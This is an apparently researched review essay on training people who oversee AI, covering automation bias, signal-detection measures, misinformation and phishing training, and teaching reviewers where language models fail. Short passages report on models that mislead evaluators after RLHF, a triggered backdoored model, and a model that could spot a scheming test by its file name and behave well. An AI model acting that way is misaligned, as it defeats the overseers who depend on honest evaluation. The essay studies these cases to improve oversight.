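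Dissanayake and colleagues saw something similar when programmers produced evidence of a defect and did not recognise what it meant. A reviewer may likewise open the source a chatbot cites, see that it exists and is on the right subject, and miss that it contradicts the answer. Training that rewards people for the number of checks they make could encourage this kind of checking. It would be safer to ask trainees what each check showed, as the Berlin researchers did, and to ask before revealing the error.

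Operators also check less thoroughly when a check takes more work. In the experiment with 56 students, some diagnoses could be verified from two readings, and students with an aid looked at 97.6% of what they needed. For the hardest diagnoses, they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened, and they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. The students whose aid carried out repairs by itself were the most likely to skip these active tests. Both percentages are high, but the students had a short list of readings that would settle the question, which nobody has when checking a research report or a thousand lines of code.

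### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. This seems to contradict everything above, and it is odd coming from Manzey, who had helped to run the Berlin experiments. The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

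The two positions are largely compatible if training with failures makes automation bias less common without eliminating it. Preventing the bias would mean eliminating it, which the Berlin training did not do. Nearly a fifth of the students who had met missed alarms in training still failed to notice the next one, and two of the 44 who had met a false diagnosis accepted another. "Simple practice" also need not include failures, and someone who practises for weeks with an aid that works well learns mainly that it works well. Manzey and colleagues cite the review when they suggest that training should include experience of failures.

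People may still disagree about how much such training would achieve outside the laboratory. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and attend to the manual tasks at the expense of the automated one. Training doesn't remove those other tasks, so a reviewer who verifies every claim in a quiet training session may go back to skimming when she has forty reports to approve by the end of the day. The students did have side jobs during the test, so the effect of the training survived some competition for their attention, but the jobs were light and the test came within hours of the training. The students were also new to the task and knew that somebody was recording every click.

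The review's finding about experts is the stronger reason for caution. Professional overseers have usually seen AI systems fail many times before they start any training, so they are more like the warned-only students who had already experienced a missed alarm. If people learn as much from one real failure as from two staged ones, a persona that shows overseers familiar errors may add little. Going by the Berlin results, it would be more useful for showing them kinds of failure that have never misled them, or that misled them without their finding out.

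## Does practice sharpen judgement or only make people more suspicious?

Someone who catches more errors after practice may have learned to recognise errors, or may be flagging more of everything. Studies that count only caught errors can't show which. The studies that also count false alarms suggest that practice with feedback improves judgement a little and often makes people more suspicious as well.

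### Separating judgement from suspicion

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's judgement and her general suspiciousness as separate quantities. Suppose every output arouses some suspicion in her, and she flags it when that suspicion passes a threshold. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound outputs arouse more than some flawed ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve for sound outputs and another of the same width for flawed ones, her sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two peaks. Her response bias (c) is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to her threshold.

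Nobody can observe these curves, but her hit rate and false-alarm rate are enough to calculate both numbers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell flawed outputs from sound ones. A lower c means she flags outputs more readily.

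The experts in the EduPanel study had a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Since z(44%) is −0.15 and z(10%) is −1.28, their d′ was −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13. Here are two things that training might do to a reviewer who starts at that level:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| After training that raises suspicion | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
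| After training that improves judgement | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Both kinds of training raise the hit rate to 60%, but the reviewer in the second row is no better than before at telling flawed work from sound work. She could have got the same result by deciding to flag more work.

The last row shows that a lower c doesn't always mean more suspicion. This reviewer flags sound work exactly as often as before, but c still falls because flawed outputs now stand out more, which moves the midpoint between the curves. Looking at the false-alarm rate alongside c is therefore safer.

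The written lesson that Puppart and Aru tested looks worse by this measure. Their results give a d′ of about 0.36 for the pupils who had read about ChatGPT's failings and about 0.73 for the others. The study had few pupils, so the lesson may not have harmed their judgement, but there is no sign that it helped.

The formulas don't give a usable score when a trainee catches every flaw or never raises a false alarm, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. One common correction adds half a hit to the hits and one to the number of flawed outputs, and does the same for false alarms. For someone who caught both of two flawed answers, this lowers the hit rate from 100% to 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. A change that large means the test was too short to measure her judgement. A trainer would need many more outputs than the six in the online-shop exercise.

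### Better explained advice made people less suspicious

Suspicion can also fall without any change in judgement. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. Everyone saw advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, which was right three times in four. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the car's specifications, or both.

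Overruling the AI is the equivalent of flagging an output here, so overruling wrong advice counts as a hit and overruling right advice as a false alarm. The percentages for the groups that saw the least and the most give these results:

| | Overruled wrong advice | Overruled right advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

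People who saw more made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%), but mainly because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. The small difference in d′ is weak evidence of better judgement, since Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the effect of either addition depended on whether the advice was right. Always following the AI would have given a score of 75%, higher than any group's.

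Showing people the separate verdicts made a difference only when the verdicts agreed. It then cut the share of wrong advice that people overruled from 37.5% to 25%. The researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

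The experiment didn't train anyone, and car buyers are very different from professional reviewers. But it shows that people can score higher on correct decisions while catching fewer of the AI's errors, so a trial of overseers shouldn't rely on that score alone.

Other research on AI advice rarely separates better judgement from greater suspicion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates 18 studies of how people deal with AI answers that may be false, and only one of them lists sensitivity and response bias among its outcomes. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. One intervention made people more sceptical of AI without reducing the influence of its false statements. Describing where a particular system tends to fail was more promising, and helped people verify its errors in three types of task.

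*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should and not when they shouldn't. Attempts to improve this reliance worked in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so it is unclear how professionals would respond.

### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

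The longest argument over judgement and suspicion concerns two online games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player builds a following by spreading false stories and learns six techniques for misleading people, such as impersonating others and spreading conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. The designers hoped that a small dose of misinformation would protect players against it later, as a vaccine does against a virus. In early studies, people rated false posts as less reliable after playing, and the designers concluded that the games worked.

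Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five papers on the games to see what had happened to ratings of true posts. People had rated the posts on a seven-point scale, so the researchers could use a measure that makes fewer assumptions than d′. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true post above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Their measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, and a higher number means that a person is readier to call everything false. These are the results of three of the experiments that had comparison groups:

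| Group | AUC before, after | Bias before, after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News* (96 people) | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Comparison group (102) | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Bad News* (58) | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Comparison group (60) | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| *Go Viral!* (151) | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Comparison group (235) | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Players became clearly more suspicious in all three experiments. Their judgement improved reliably only in the third experiment, where the comparison group improved nearly as much without playing the game.

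Independent experiments mostly agree. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of students repeated one of the original studies with 353 people in total and a larger number of true posts. Playing the game lowered belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51, with no detectable effect on people's ability to tell them apart.

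One large study in India found that judgement improved after the game, but everyone rated the same set of headlines before playing and a second set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the experiment with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. The game had no significant effect on either judgement or suspicion. Any before-and-after test of overseers would need the same precaution, since it is hard to write two sets of errors that are equally difficult to find.

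The games' supporters have a strong reply in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025). Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, though some of the experiments used videos instead of games. They found that the training consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news and did not make them more suspicious overall.

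The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this analysis careful and says it moved him towards thinking the training works. But he points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended group of researchers. If their false headlines share telltale signs that real misinformation lacks, people could get better at the test without getting much better at reading the news. More experiments of the same kind would not reveal the problem. A company that wrote the planted errors for both its training and its test could overestimate its training in the same way.

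Some versions of the games probably improve judgement slightly, but the early studies probably counted a good deal of suspicion as skill. The games are also a poor model of a flawed persona, because players spend their time producing misinformation and get little practice at judging it.

### Practice at judging headlines

*An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026) tested a method much closer to the proposed training. People first read 32 headlines labelled true or false. They then judged 32 more, learning after each one whether they had been right. Half the headlines were false, and nobody told them what to look for. Afterwards they rated a new set, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not practised.

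| Experiment | People | AUC without practice, with practice | Bias without practice, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 214 | 0.70, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.19 |
| Second | 483 | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.12, 0.18 |
| Third | 438 | 0.74, 0.78 | 0.08, 0.26 |

Practice made people more suspicious in every experiment. It also improved their judgement in the first and third experiments, while the difference in the second could be due to chance. The gains were small. In the third experiment, a typical person who had practised would rank a true headline above a false one 78 times in 100, compared with 74 for someone who hadn't. A month after the second experiment, the researchers tested people again and found no benefit.

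The order of the exercises may have mattered. In the second experiment, the headlines got harder as the practice went on, and people earned badges for their scores, so they could see themselves doing worse. The researchers suspected that this had discouraged them. The third experiment started with the hardest headlines and gave the strongest evidence of better judgement. But the researchers also changed other things, including what the comparison group did, so the order may not explain the stronger result.

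Practice might help reviewers of AI work more than it helps people judging headlines. A reader shown a headline and a picture has almost nothing to check, so she can learn only what false headlines tend to look like. A reviewer can rerun the code or open the source, and practice could teach her which checks expose which errors.

Feedback seems to be what makes practice useful. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) had 191 people play the game *Bad News* and then rate 12 posts. Half of them learned after each post whether it was real and which trick, if any, it used. Everyone also rated a different set of posts before the game and again a week later. In the later ratings, people who had received feedback trusted false posts less and real posts more than those who had played and rated without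 it.

A flaw in the first experiment was that people earned praise only for extreme ratings, such as 1 or 2 out of 7 for a false post. Someone who learns to use the ends of the scale will show a bigger gap between her ratings of real and false posts even if she is no better at telling them apart. A second experiment, with 312 people, therefore included a group who were told only whether each rating was on the right side of the scale. This group also trusted false posts less and real posts more a week later. People who were also asked to name the trick did not improve further, and their ratings of false posts were not clearly better than those of people who got no feedback.

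Leder and colleagues added short feedback exercises to the public versions of two similar games, *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*. In *Harmony Square*, players who wrongly rejected a real headline saw a warning against being too sceptical. In the largest test, with 2,558 *Bad News* players, suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations without the exercise and by 0.16 with it, according to figures compiled by Seabrooke and colleagues. Judgement improved by only 0.06 standard deviations with the exercise. Leder and colleagues ran the two versions in different weeks instead of assigning players at random, so the two groups of players may also have differed.

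These results are a good reason to include plenty of sound answers in a flawed persona's work and to tell trainees about their false alarms as well as their misses. A trainee who hears only about the errors she missed has an incentive to flag more answers next time.

### Lies and phishing emails

Training people to detect lies has a slightly better record. In 2016 Hauch and colleagues combined 30 studies comparing trained and untrained people. Training improved overall accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, trained people were 0.42 standard deviations better at recognising lies and about as good as untrained people at recognising truths (a difference of 0.06). This looks like better judgement, because people who had only become more suspicious would have done worse on the truths.

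Training on what speakers say helped most, while practice with feedback and training on body language had only small effects. This fits the debugging study by Zhang and colleagues, in which students improved reliably only when practice came with guidance on the particular program.

Phishing simulations are the closest thing many offices have to planted errors. A company sends its staff fake emails asking them to click on a link or type in a password, and anyone who falls for one sees a page of advice. In 2022 Lain and colleagues reported a 15-month trial with more than 14,000 employees of one company. The advice pages did not make people harder to fool and may have made them easier to fool. In 2025 Ho and colleagues reported an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Those who received training fell for the fake emails only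 about 1.7 percentage points less often than those who did not.

These are the largest trials of planted errors in real work, and they are discouraging. But the training reached people only after they had made a mistake, in the middle of a working day, and Ho and colleagues found that most spent very little time on it. An overseer in a training session would at least be there to learn. Click rates also count only the fake emails people failed to spot, so even a sharp fall would not have shown how many genuine emails they had started to ignore.

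### When errors are rare

About half the items in most training exercises are flawed, but in an overseer's job it may be one in fifty or fewer. This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

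In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues had people search X-ray images of luggage and traced the effect to response bias. People could tell a weapon from a hairdryer as well as before, but they had become more reluctant to report a weapon. A reviewer could therefore leave training with a good hit rate and lose much of it after a few weeks of reviewing mostly sound work, without becoming any worse at telling errors from sound work.

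When flaws are rare, even a reviewer whose hit rate does not fall will raise mostly false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, a reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% correctly flags 12 outputs and wrongly flags 98, so only 12 of the 110 flags are right.

The same numbers show how much extra work suspicion can create. If training moves a reviewer from the first row of the table of d′ values to the second, she catches about three more flawed outputs in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 98 more sound ones. If clearing each false alarm takes five minutes, that is about eight hours of work to catch three errors. That could be well worth it if the errors are security holes in a bank's software, but not if they are misspelled names. So training that only makes people more suspicious can be useful, but an employer could probably get the same effect by telling reviewers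 to flag more outputs.

Airports try to make up for the rarity of real threats by showing baggage screeners fictional ones. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fictional, and her employer can track how many she catches. This gives screeners regular practice during live work on cases where the correct answer is known. However, if every screener at an airport gets this practice, it is hard to tell how much it improves their performance, because there is nobody to compare them with.

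The best evidence for the idea comes from experiments that briefly made targets common. In the luggage experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that brief practice with many weapons and full feedback kept people's response bias at a sensible level when weapons became rare again and the feedback stopped. In 2013 they reported similar results for 125 newly trained American airport screeners. The screeners first searched three batches of simulated bags in which at most 5% contained a threat. They then searched a batch with feedback in which half the bags contained a threat, followed by a final batch with few threats. They caught more threats in the final batch than in the first three, and were more willing to report them. Everyone searched the batches in the same order, so part of the improvement may have come from extra practice.

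For overseers, the equivalent would be a few minutes with a flawed persona at the start of a shift. Going by the luggage experiments, this would mainly help people who can already recognise the errors but no longer expect them.

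## Does practice carry over to the errors that language models really make?

Nobody seems to have trained reviewers on a frontier model's errors and then tested whether they caught new ones. The closest studies taught people where a much weaker model, GPT-3.5, tended to fail. The lessons did not make people more accurate when working with the model. In a later study, the same lessons seemed to help people predict the model's failures, but the scoring method may account for much of that gain. Predictions also got far worse on some subjects.

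### Lessons about where a model fails

A failure pattern is a general description of the cases a model tends to get wrong, such as questions that involve calculation. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a system that finds and teaches such patterns. They first recorded when people followed an AI's advice and when they ignored it. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people tended to choose wrongly. A language model described each group in words, and the system refined the description by looking for cases that didn't fit it. For one group of road photographs, the first description mentioned highways at night in any weather. The system found a busy city street at night that resembled the description but was outside the group, and the final version specified an uncongested highway.

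Each pattern became a short lesson. The learner did one example with the AI's answer in view, then found out whether she and the AI were right. Next, she saw the general rule and more examples of it. At the end, she repeated any lesson whose example she had got wrong. This is close to practice with a flawed persona, except that the errors occurred naturally and the learner was told the pattern behind them.

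In one study, Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated AI with weak spots they had chosen, and asked learners to describe those weak spots in their own words. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed better afterwards.

They tried the new lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, people could see GPT-3.5's answer and a one-sentence explanation as they answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from marketing to machine learning.

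| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons helped with the photographs but made no difference with the language model. With the photographs, people who had taken the lessons used the AI's answer more often (26% of the time against 17%), so they may have improved partly by accepting good advice they would otherwise have ignored, rather than by getting better at catching errors.

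Another group practised on photographs with feedback but never saw the general rules. They scored 80.4%, which was not reliably better than having no lessons. Their examples also came from a different algorithm, which may have affected the result. Still, the result fits the debugging study by Zhang and colleagues, in which practice without guidance did not reliably help.

Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why the lessons failed with GPT-3.5. The model had far more knowledge than the participants, and someone who suspects a wrong answer gains little if she can't work out the right one. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included statements of uncertainty, which warned people whether or not they had taken the lessons.

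### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out what had gone wrong. They first asked whether GPT-3.5 had any failure patterns worth teaching, and defined two measures to decide:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

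Suppose a chatbot at the online shop has answered 200 questions, 40 of them wrongly. A trainer is considering three rules about where it fails:

| The chatbot is unreliable on questions about... | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| money | 36 | 114 | 90% | 0.32 |
| refunds | 18 | 12 | 45% | 1.5 |
| leap years | 2 | 1 | 5% | 2 |

The rule about money covers nearly every error, but it is a very weak warning because the chatbot gets wrong 24% of the questions the rule covers, compared with 20% of all questions. The rule about leap years is a strong warning but almost never applies, so the rule about refunds is the one to teach.

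Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three such questions wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). On a set of school maths problems, five types of problem met this standard for GPT-3.5 and together covered 37.6% of its errors.

The method that Mozannar and colleagues used was poor at finding patterns like these. Stringham and colleagues compared its descriptions of GPT-3.5's errors on another set of maths questions with the patterns they already knew about, and the descriptions scored between 2.4 and 3.1 out of 5. When they gave the wrong answers to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, and asked what the answers had in common, its descriptions scored about 4.4. Some of the original lessons may therefore have been too vague or inaccurate to help anyone.

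A trainer who plants errors knows their pattern from the start, but she faces the same choice between broad rules and narrow ones. She can't tell from the persona's errors whether the type she is teaching accounts for many of the real model's errors, because she chose how often the persona makes each type. To find out, she needs a sample of the real model's errors.

### Predicting failures

Accuracy may also have been the wrong thing to measure, since a person can know that a model is likely to fail on a question without being able to answer it herself. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people to predict where GPT-3.5 would fail. They recruited 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, who looked at 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use the model for each or were uncertain. The participants then took lessons based on the original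 descriptions and judged the same questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and chance alone would rarely produce it. However, nobody took the test twice without the lessons, so some of the gain could come from seeing the same questions again. The participants also came from the researchers' network and may have tried harder than most people would.

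The scoring is a more serious problem. Five of the questions seem to have fitted none of the lessons, and the credited answer for these was apparently "uncertain". Scores on them rose from 0% before the lessons to 63% after, but participants could hardly have known beforehand that no lesson applied, because they had no descriptions to compare the questions with. A gain of 63 points on a quarter of the questions would raise the average score by about 16 points. The average gain was 20 points for participants without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for the others, so most of it could come from these five questions.

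The results for individual subjects are more informative, though each rests on few answers:

| Subject | Correct predictions before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |

Participants learned what the lessons stated explicitly about general facts and elementary maths, but they did worse on subjects that only resembled something in the lessons. One lesson warned that the model was bad at maths questions with calculations, and participants seem to have applied this to machine learning, where it was wrong. Another said that the model was good at questions related to sociology, and they seem to have extended this to moral scenarios. Their predictions of failure on those questions fell from 16 before the lessons to three afterwards.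 The second mistake is worse for an overseer, because she would stop checking where the model is weak.

The operators in the Berlin experiments had the opposite problem, since they became warier only of the function that had failed. A trainer therefore needs to test trainees both on cases that fit the pattern and on cases just outside it.

An overseer who accurately predicts which topics a chatbot handles badly, such as refunds, knows which answers to check closely, but she still has to find what is wrong with them.

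### Mistakes that a person would not make

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example of the "alien mistakes" that a trainer might never think to plant. Suppose a research agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) and saves it as `scheming_test.py`. If the other model can see the file name, it can work out what the test is for and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.

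Once somebody has noticed such an error, a trainer can plant it. To prepare reviewers for errors that nobody has noticed, the trainer could teach habits of checking instead of a list of known errors. For example, a reviewer who always asks what the model under test could see would catch both the file name and a revealing comment in the code.

Zhang and colleagues' study offers some support for this approach. Students who had practised with steps specific to one program did better on different programs without any guidance, so they seem to have learned a general habit from particular cases. This suggests that a trainer should demonstrate a check on many different errors and then test whether trainees use it on a type they haven't met. However, the study used planted bugs, so it didn't test whether the habit would work on a model's own mistakes.

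### Errors that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval leaves a model with errors that people overlook. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. The researchers trained small models with stand-ins for human approval. For programming, they based the reward on whether each program passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

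The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors harder to catch. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% on one version of a reading task, and from 30% to 48% in programming. The flawed programs were harder to read, passed the evaluators' own tests, and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

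These figures may be unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found major bugs that they think could explain much of the result. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. That argument is still plausible, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how large the effect is in current models.

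Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but did little better than guessing on the errors of Wen and colleagues' own models. This is weak evidence about people, because the detector was software and the models on which it failed were produced by the disputed training. It does show that a method can work well on deliberate flaws but poorly on other errors.

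A trainer could build her exercises from the planted errors that most untrained reviewers miss. She could also look for the shortcuts reviewers take that let errors through. In the pilot study, evaluators wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. People can learn to test more complicated inputs, which would catch programs that pass only easy tests.

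This advantage might not last. If developers used the trained reviewers' approval to train the next model, its remaining errors would tend to be ones that even those reviewers miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses training human judges but expects this not to be enough for the hardest research tasks, because training can't remove some limits of human judgement. It looks instead to methods that break a task into pieces that are easier to judge. But it acknowledges that people would still have to judge some of the pieces, and training could help them do that better.

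### New models fail in new places

Lessons about one model can go out of date when the next one arrives. On the same school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five error patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5 but only one for GPT-4o, which covered 11.2% of GPT-4o's errors. Part of the drop follows from the definition of a pattern, since a more accurate model fails a third of the time on fewer types of question. The drop still matters in practice, because current models are far stronger than either of these, and as models improve, a larger share of their errors may fall outside any rule worth remembering.

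Lessons from older models could also do harm. A reviewer who had learned to distrust GPT-3.5's arithmetic might spend time rechecking sums that a newer model gets right, and have less time to check its other work.

One answer is a short refresher for each new model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who found out the right answer after each piece of advice learned within a few rounds how far to rely on a model. The researchers point out that such feedback may be rare in ordinary use, because people mostly consult models about things they don't know, but a training session can supply it. However, the experiment tested how much people relied on the model's advice, and a reviewer with the right overall level of trust may still be unable to say which answer is wrong. Trainers would also have to find the new model's weak spots before they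 could write the refresher.

Habits of checking should stay useful longer than lists of errors, because opening a cited source or recomputing a total works on any model. But some habits depend on weaknesses that models may lose, such as a tendency to contradict themselves under questioning.

### How much depends on knowing the subject

In a separate project, some of the researchers behind FindTheFlaws tested how well people can judge a model's answers in subjects they know little about. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

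In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's initial answer was wrong for exactly one of the four. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as asking about each possible answer separately. Participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer.

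When that answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 participants still ended up right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Only one of the 72 reported already knowing the answer. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Some of them may have been lucky, but people can apparently sometimes catch errors in a subject they don't know. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions will keep working, because a more capable model may be wrong consistently, and a deceptive one could avoid contradicting itself.

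Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong, but not reliably more accurate overall. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests an exercise in which trainees must argue against the persona's answer before they judge it.

The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with its reasons, and researched each question for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Afterwards, they were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and each one that people verified may have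 made the conclusion seem more likely.

Half the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as freelancers with it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. However, the guidance tested was mediocre, since experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

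Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Skilled researchers may therefore do better if they form a view before they see the model's, though a group of ten is too small to establish this. The experts in the study by Dong and colleagues formed their own view first and still missed many planted errors.

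Good results that come from subject knowledge can look like skill at oversight. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. As models learn more, there will be fewer questions that a person can answer and the model can't.

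Professional experience is also a poor guide to how well someone will judge AI advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online crowdworkers. The task was to decide whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, for instance by mentioning the pupil's effort instead of just saying "good job". Everyone first took a short lesson on effective praise. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time, and the researchers presented it in four ways, with and without explanations. Averaged over the four, the results give the following measures of sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c):

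| | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 30% | 20% |
| Overruled right advice | 18% | 11% |
| d′ | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| c | 0.71 | 1.03 |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors, but only because they overruled it more often. They were no better than the crowdworkers at telling right advice from wrong. Since most of the advice was right, their extra suspicion lowered their overall accuracy.

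This doesn't rule out a benefit from subject knowledge, because the tutors showed no sign of knowing more about the task. Without AI, they did no better than the crowdworkers, perhaps because the short lesson had taught both groups what they needed. Dissanayake and colleagues' advanced programmers, who presumably did know more than the beginners, also fixed more defects.

Before training reviewers on a flawed persona, an employer could find out whether they miss errors because they check poorly or because they don't know the subject. Reviewers who miss an error would do that part of the task again on a similar case, without the AI's answer. Those who succeed, as nearly all the unaided Berlin students did, might benefit from practice at checking, while the rest need to learn the subject first.

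## What practice on planted flaws do reviewers, red-teamers and model auditors get now?

AI companies already plant flaws in model outputs, and sometimes in whole models, mainly to train AI critics or test auditing methods. The people who take part get some practice, but none of the studies below measured whether it made them better at the job.

### Reviewers who planted bugs for an AI critic

OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out what was wrong with code, mostly using bugs that people had planted (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). A contractor edited a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then wrote the comment she would have left if she had caught the bug in someone else's work. She also ran an existing AI critic on the code three times, and was supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. Finally,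 she ranked four reviews of the code, three written by AI and one made from her own comment. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind of review that contractors ranked highly.

A trainer could also use the steps before the ranking to prepare exercises for people, since they produce a planted error, an explanation and a rough check of difficulty. The check made the bugs noticeably harder for the researchers to find, although in FindTheFlaws people caught nearly all the bugs that GPT-4 had missed. Two contractors comparing the same pair of reviews often disagreed about which was better, but they agreed more often when they had a description of the planted bug as an answer key.

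Contractors from the same pool also reviewed code in which somebody else had planted bugs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

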